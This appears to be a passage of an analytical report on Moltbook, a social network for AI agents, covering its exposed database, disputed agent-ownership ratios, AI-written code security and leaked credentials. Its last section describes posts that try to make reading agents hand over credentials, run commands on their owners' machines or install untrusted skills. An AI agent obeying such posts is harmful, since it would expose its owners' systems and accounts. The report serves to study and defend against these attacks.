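Meta announced on 10 March that it had agreed to buy Moltbook (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). The price is not public. Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's advanced AI division, on 16 March. In its statement, Meta praised Moltbook's "always-on directory" for connecting agents and promised "secure agentic experiences". Neowin quoted that phrase alongside the site's failure to turn on Row Level Security. Meta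 did not say in the statement whether it had reviewed Moltbook's database or what it planned to change.

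## What the case showed about quickly built agent platforms

Wiz also concluded that a small number of people ran Moltbook's huge population of agents, and that software built by AI was prone to this kind of exposure. Both conclusions contain some truth, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the flaw itself.

### The 88-to-1 ratio

The database listed about 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded from this that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The average is correct, but almost no owner had close to 88 agents.

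One reason is that Nagli had inflated the total himself. Huamani reported for the Associated Press that Nagli said he had directed his own AI agent to register a million accounts. If Wiz's total included all of them, about 500,000 others remain, or 29 per owner, compared with 59 per owner if it included only half. Wiz's report warns that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, but does not mention that its own researcher had done much the same.

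Huamani does not date the registrations, but the site's running total indicates roughly when most of them happened. Moltbook had about 1.5 million agents when Wiz looked, about 1.6 million on 2 February, and slightly more on 5 February, the day before the article appeared. Another million accounts in that period would have taken the total past 2.5 million. So unless Moltbook deleted Nagli's accounts or left them out of its count, most of them were already in the total that Wiz divided.

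A sudden mass registration also fits the site's growth. The home page showed 32,912 agents on 30 January, and Li reports just over 150,000 for the first 72 hours, so more than a million accounts must have appeared within a day or two. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses suggesting that a large fraction of the 1.5 million accounts may share a single network origin, as they would if one person's script had created them.

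Even without Nagli's accounts, the ratio would be misleading, because most agents had no recorded owner. O'Reilly counted about 1.47 million unclaimed agents and just over 16,000 claimed ones, or roughly one claimed agent for each of the 17,000 owners Wiz counted. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each own one agent on the example forum, and a stranger's script registers another 261 that nobody claims. The forum now has 264 agents and three owners, a ratio of 88 to 1, even though each owner has only one agent.

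The answer depends almost entirely on which accounts go into the division:

| Accounts counted | Number | Per owner, with 17,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| All registered agents | About 1.5 million | 88 |
| Registered agents without Nagli's million | About 500,000 | 29 |
| Agents that had posted by 2 February | 20,894 | 1.2 |
| Claimed agents | About 16,000 | 0.9 |

Nor is 17,000 the number of people behind the site, since it leaves out anyone who registered an agent and never claimed it.

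Later data suggest that one agent per owner was normal. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents by early March, and all but eight of them had a single agent. They conclude that there were no bot farms, which goes too far because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of those in their data had the default picture and no description. Li found 1,448 groups of agents with nearly identical names, including 167 agents that shared the name "coalition_node". In Li's data, four accounts that seem to have had a single operator wrote 32% of the comments up to 5 February. Some people therefore did run fleets of agents, though most owners probably did not.

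Even so, Moltbook's headline number measured only how many times someone had sent a registration request. Nagli's million accounts are the best proof that the site did not limit registrations, and it also did not check who or what was registering.

The share of claimed agents has since grown from about 1% in early February to 7% in June, when the home page listed 206,839 "human-verified" (claimed) agents out of 2,895,874. The unclaimed accounts seem to contribute little to the forum. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of what keeps agents' posts original, 97% of the 181,946 agents in the data had an owner's X account on their profile. An agent's claimed status doesn't establish that an AI writes its posts, or that the AI does so without the owner's direction.

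### Posting times as evidence of human control

Li tried to determine how many of the active agents were acting on their own. OpenClaw agents check Moltbook on a timer, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals and that a person stepping in would disturb the pattern.

The study measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 30 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and 14 hours also average four hours but give about 1.4.

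Li collected posts and comments from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days and could classify the 9,838 that had posted at least five times:

| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

*When Agents Talk* cites this as an estimate that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence. But 5,387 is less than 10% of the accounts Li observed, and 82% of them posted too rarely to classify.

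An agent can also post unevenly without any help from a person, which is the larger problem. It decides at each visit whether to post. If it visits exactly on schedule and posts at random on half of its visits, its coefficient will be about 0.7, which Li would call mixed. It would need to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to fall below 0.5. Moltbook also changed the interval between visits on 5 February, in the middle of the period Li's data covers.

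Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents in their data had irregular timing, though the typical gaps between their actions were under four minutes. One agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. Their measure included comments, which Li left out, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but theirs still shows that the timing of software can be very irregular.

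Li mainly used the outage to check the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand after the key reset, so Li expected the accounts under close human control to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

However, the outage makes an account look irregular. Suppose an agent posts every four hours except for one gap of 44 hours. Its coefficient is about 1.4 with 20 normal gaps and still above 1 with 60, so Li's method would label it human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but does not mention removing the outage. Any account that posted both before the outage and soon after it would have this long gap, which might explain much of the result.

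Li also treats the contrary claim, that agents running on their timers came back first, as support. Li acknowledges that the study had no accounts whose true status was known. Other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, had no significant relationship with timing. The study's figures are reasonable evidence that few accounts posted at regular intervals, but poor evidence of how many had a person directing them.

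### Whether AI-written code was to blame

Nagli told Fortune (2026) that Wiz had found the same simple exposure in many other vibe-coded applications, and that people had played no part in coding Moltbook. Wiz argued in its report that AI tools did not yet handle security for their users, so a person still needed to check settings such as who can read the data. It said that tools that create Supabase databases should turn on Row Level Security by default, and that hosting services should scan for exposed credentials and unsafe settings.

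The argument is plausible. Someone who asks an AI for a forum can see whether the forum works, but not whether strangers can read its database tables. Nagli told the Associated Press that people who build this way "just want it to work". A developer writing the code by hand would at least have to think about the database. Schlicht skipped that step, and so did Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, who has said "I ship code I never read", according to Gizmodo.

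Developers were leaving databases open to the internet long before AI wrote code for them, and one case can't show whether AI has made the mistake more common. Wiz does not say how many vibe-coded applications it checked, or how often it finds the same fault in human-written code. Moltbook's exposure also had several causes. The AI wrote no access rules, the database served its tables without them, and nobody tested what an outsider could retrieve. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the leak of the keys, and only the first is specific to AI-written code.

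Wiz compares Moltbook with two of its earlier findings, but neither is a close match. One is a data leak at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which Wiz does not attribute to AI-written code. The other is an "authentication bypass" at Base44, a service that builds apps from descriptions. The term means that outsiders got around a sign-in check, but Moltbook had no such check.

A much larger comparison comes from November 2026, when the security company Claroc reported finding 37,571 apps that people had built by describing them to Grok. *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (The Hacker News, 2026) says that 35,578 of them, or 95%, were open to anyone without signing in. Most were games, landing pages and calculators, which their creators may well have meant to be public. About one in ten contained internal business or personal data, and Claroc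 rated the material in roughly 2%, or about 700 apps, as a high or critical risk. One was a contractor's timesheet with every employee's password in its code.

Most of these apps were open because of a sharing setting, and the report does not attribute the exposure to missing database rules, so the 95% figure does not measure how common Moltbook's fault is. When Claroc published an app from a paid account, Grok offered a choice of who could open it, with "Anyone with the link" already selected. The links were often hard to guess, but that gave little protection because opening an app makes the visitor's computer look up its address, and some services keep searchable records of those look-ups.

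In both cases, people failed to change an open default. ChatGPT's app builder, which Claroc also tried, started with "Only me". Wiz had asked for this kind of safe default in February, though this one controls who can open an app rather than who can access rows in a database.

Claroc also built two test apps with Grok to see what protection it would add unasked, and these are closer to Moltbook:

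- **A contact list.** Grok gave it a database but no sign-in. A visitor who had not signed in could add an entry, and the next visitor saw it. As at Moltbook, a stranger could change the data.
- **A customer list for a sales team of four.** Grok added sign-in buttons on its own. But its code added each person who signed in to the team and only then checked whether they belonged to it, so everyone passed. An outsider with a Google account could view every customer, and edited one record and deleted another.

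Wiz's February remark is out of date as a general statement, because by November at least one widely available tool was adding access controls without being asked, though it got the order of two steps wrong. Two test apps from a single builder do not show how often current tools make such mistakes, or whether the best models would make them at all.

The second test app also suggests a limit to Wiz's remedy. If Row Level Security had been on by default, Schlicht's agent would have had to write rules to make Moltbook's pages work, and a careless rule could still have exposed the keys. A safe default is an improvement because it makes a missing rule noticeable, but the developer still has to test the rules the AI writes.

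### Leaked credentials and readers that act

A forum for people, if built the same way, could have exposed its database too. The consequences could be worse on a forum for agents, because agents often hold credentials for other services and may act on what they read.

No access rule could have protected the credentials that agents put in public posts. Brach and colleagues searched about 2.66 million pieces of text from the site's first 12 days and found about one match for every 13,700 pieces: 48 strings that looked like API keys, 140 that looked like passwords, and seven apparent seed phrases (word lists that restore a cryptocurrency wallet).

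The search matched patterns and did not test whether anything worked. It would have counted almost any word after "password:" as a match. It counted only strings beginning with "sk-", as OpenAI's keys do, as API keys, so it would have missed Moltbook's own agent keys. The 572 API-key matches in *Agents in the Wild* show how much these counts depend on the patterns and data used. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested a dozen apparent keys for Amazon, GitHub, Google and Stripe, and none worked, though some were several days old and their owners may have cancelled them. Public leaks were probably rare, but a single working key or seed phrase can cost its owner a lot of money.

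Posts can also do harm by what they ask of their readers. *When Agents Talk*, by 10a Labs, used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from late January to mid-February and had a security specialist review those it flagged as malicious. There were 3,378 of these, or 1.48%. They included attempts to collect credentials, commands for agents to run on their owners' machines, and encouragement to install untrusted skills. (The study's more prominent figure of 18% also covers insults and manipulative rhetoric, and it warns that the second category may catch too much.)

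On an ordinary forum, a person would have to copy and run such a command, but an OpenClaw agent might run it without its owner seeing the post. The post might not even need to contain the command if it can persuade an agent to install a malicious skill. Gizmodo reports that more than a dozen such skills had appeared on ClawHub, where OpenClaw users download skills.

10a Labs counted malicious posts but not the agents that obeyed them, and many agents may have ignored them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents largely ignored general advice in Moltbook's own files, such as to upvote good posts, unless it appeared as a step in their regular checklist, and a stranger's post carries less authority than those files.

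Even so, an attack that rarely works can be worthwhile if it takes almost no effort to repeat. 10a Labs recorded a spam campaign that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. Row Level Security could have stopped outsiders from editing other agents' posts, but it would not have stopped anyone from registering an agent and writing new ones.
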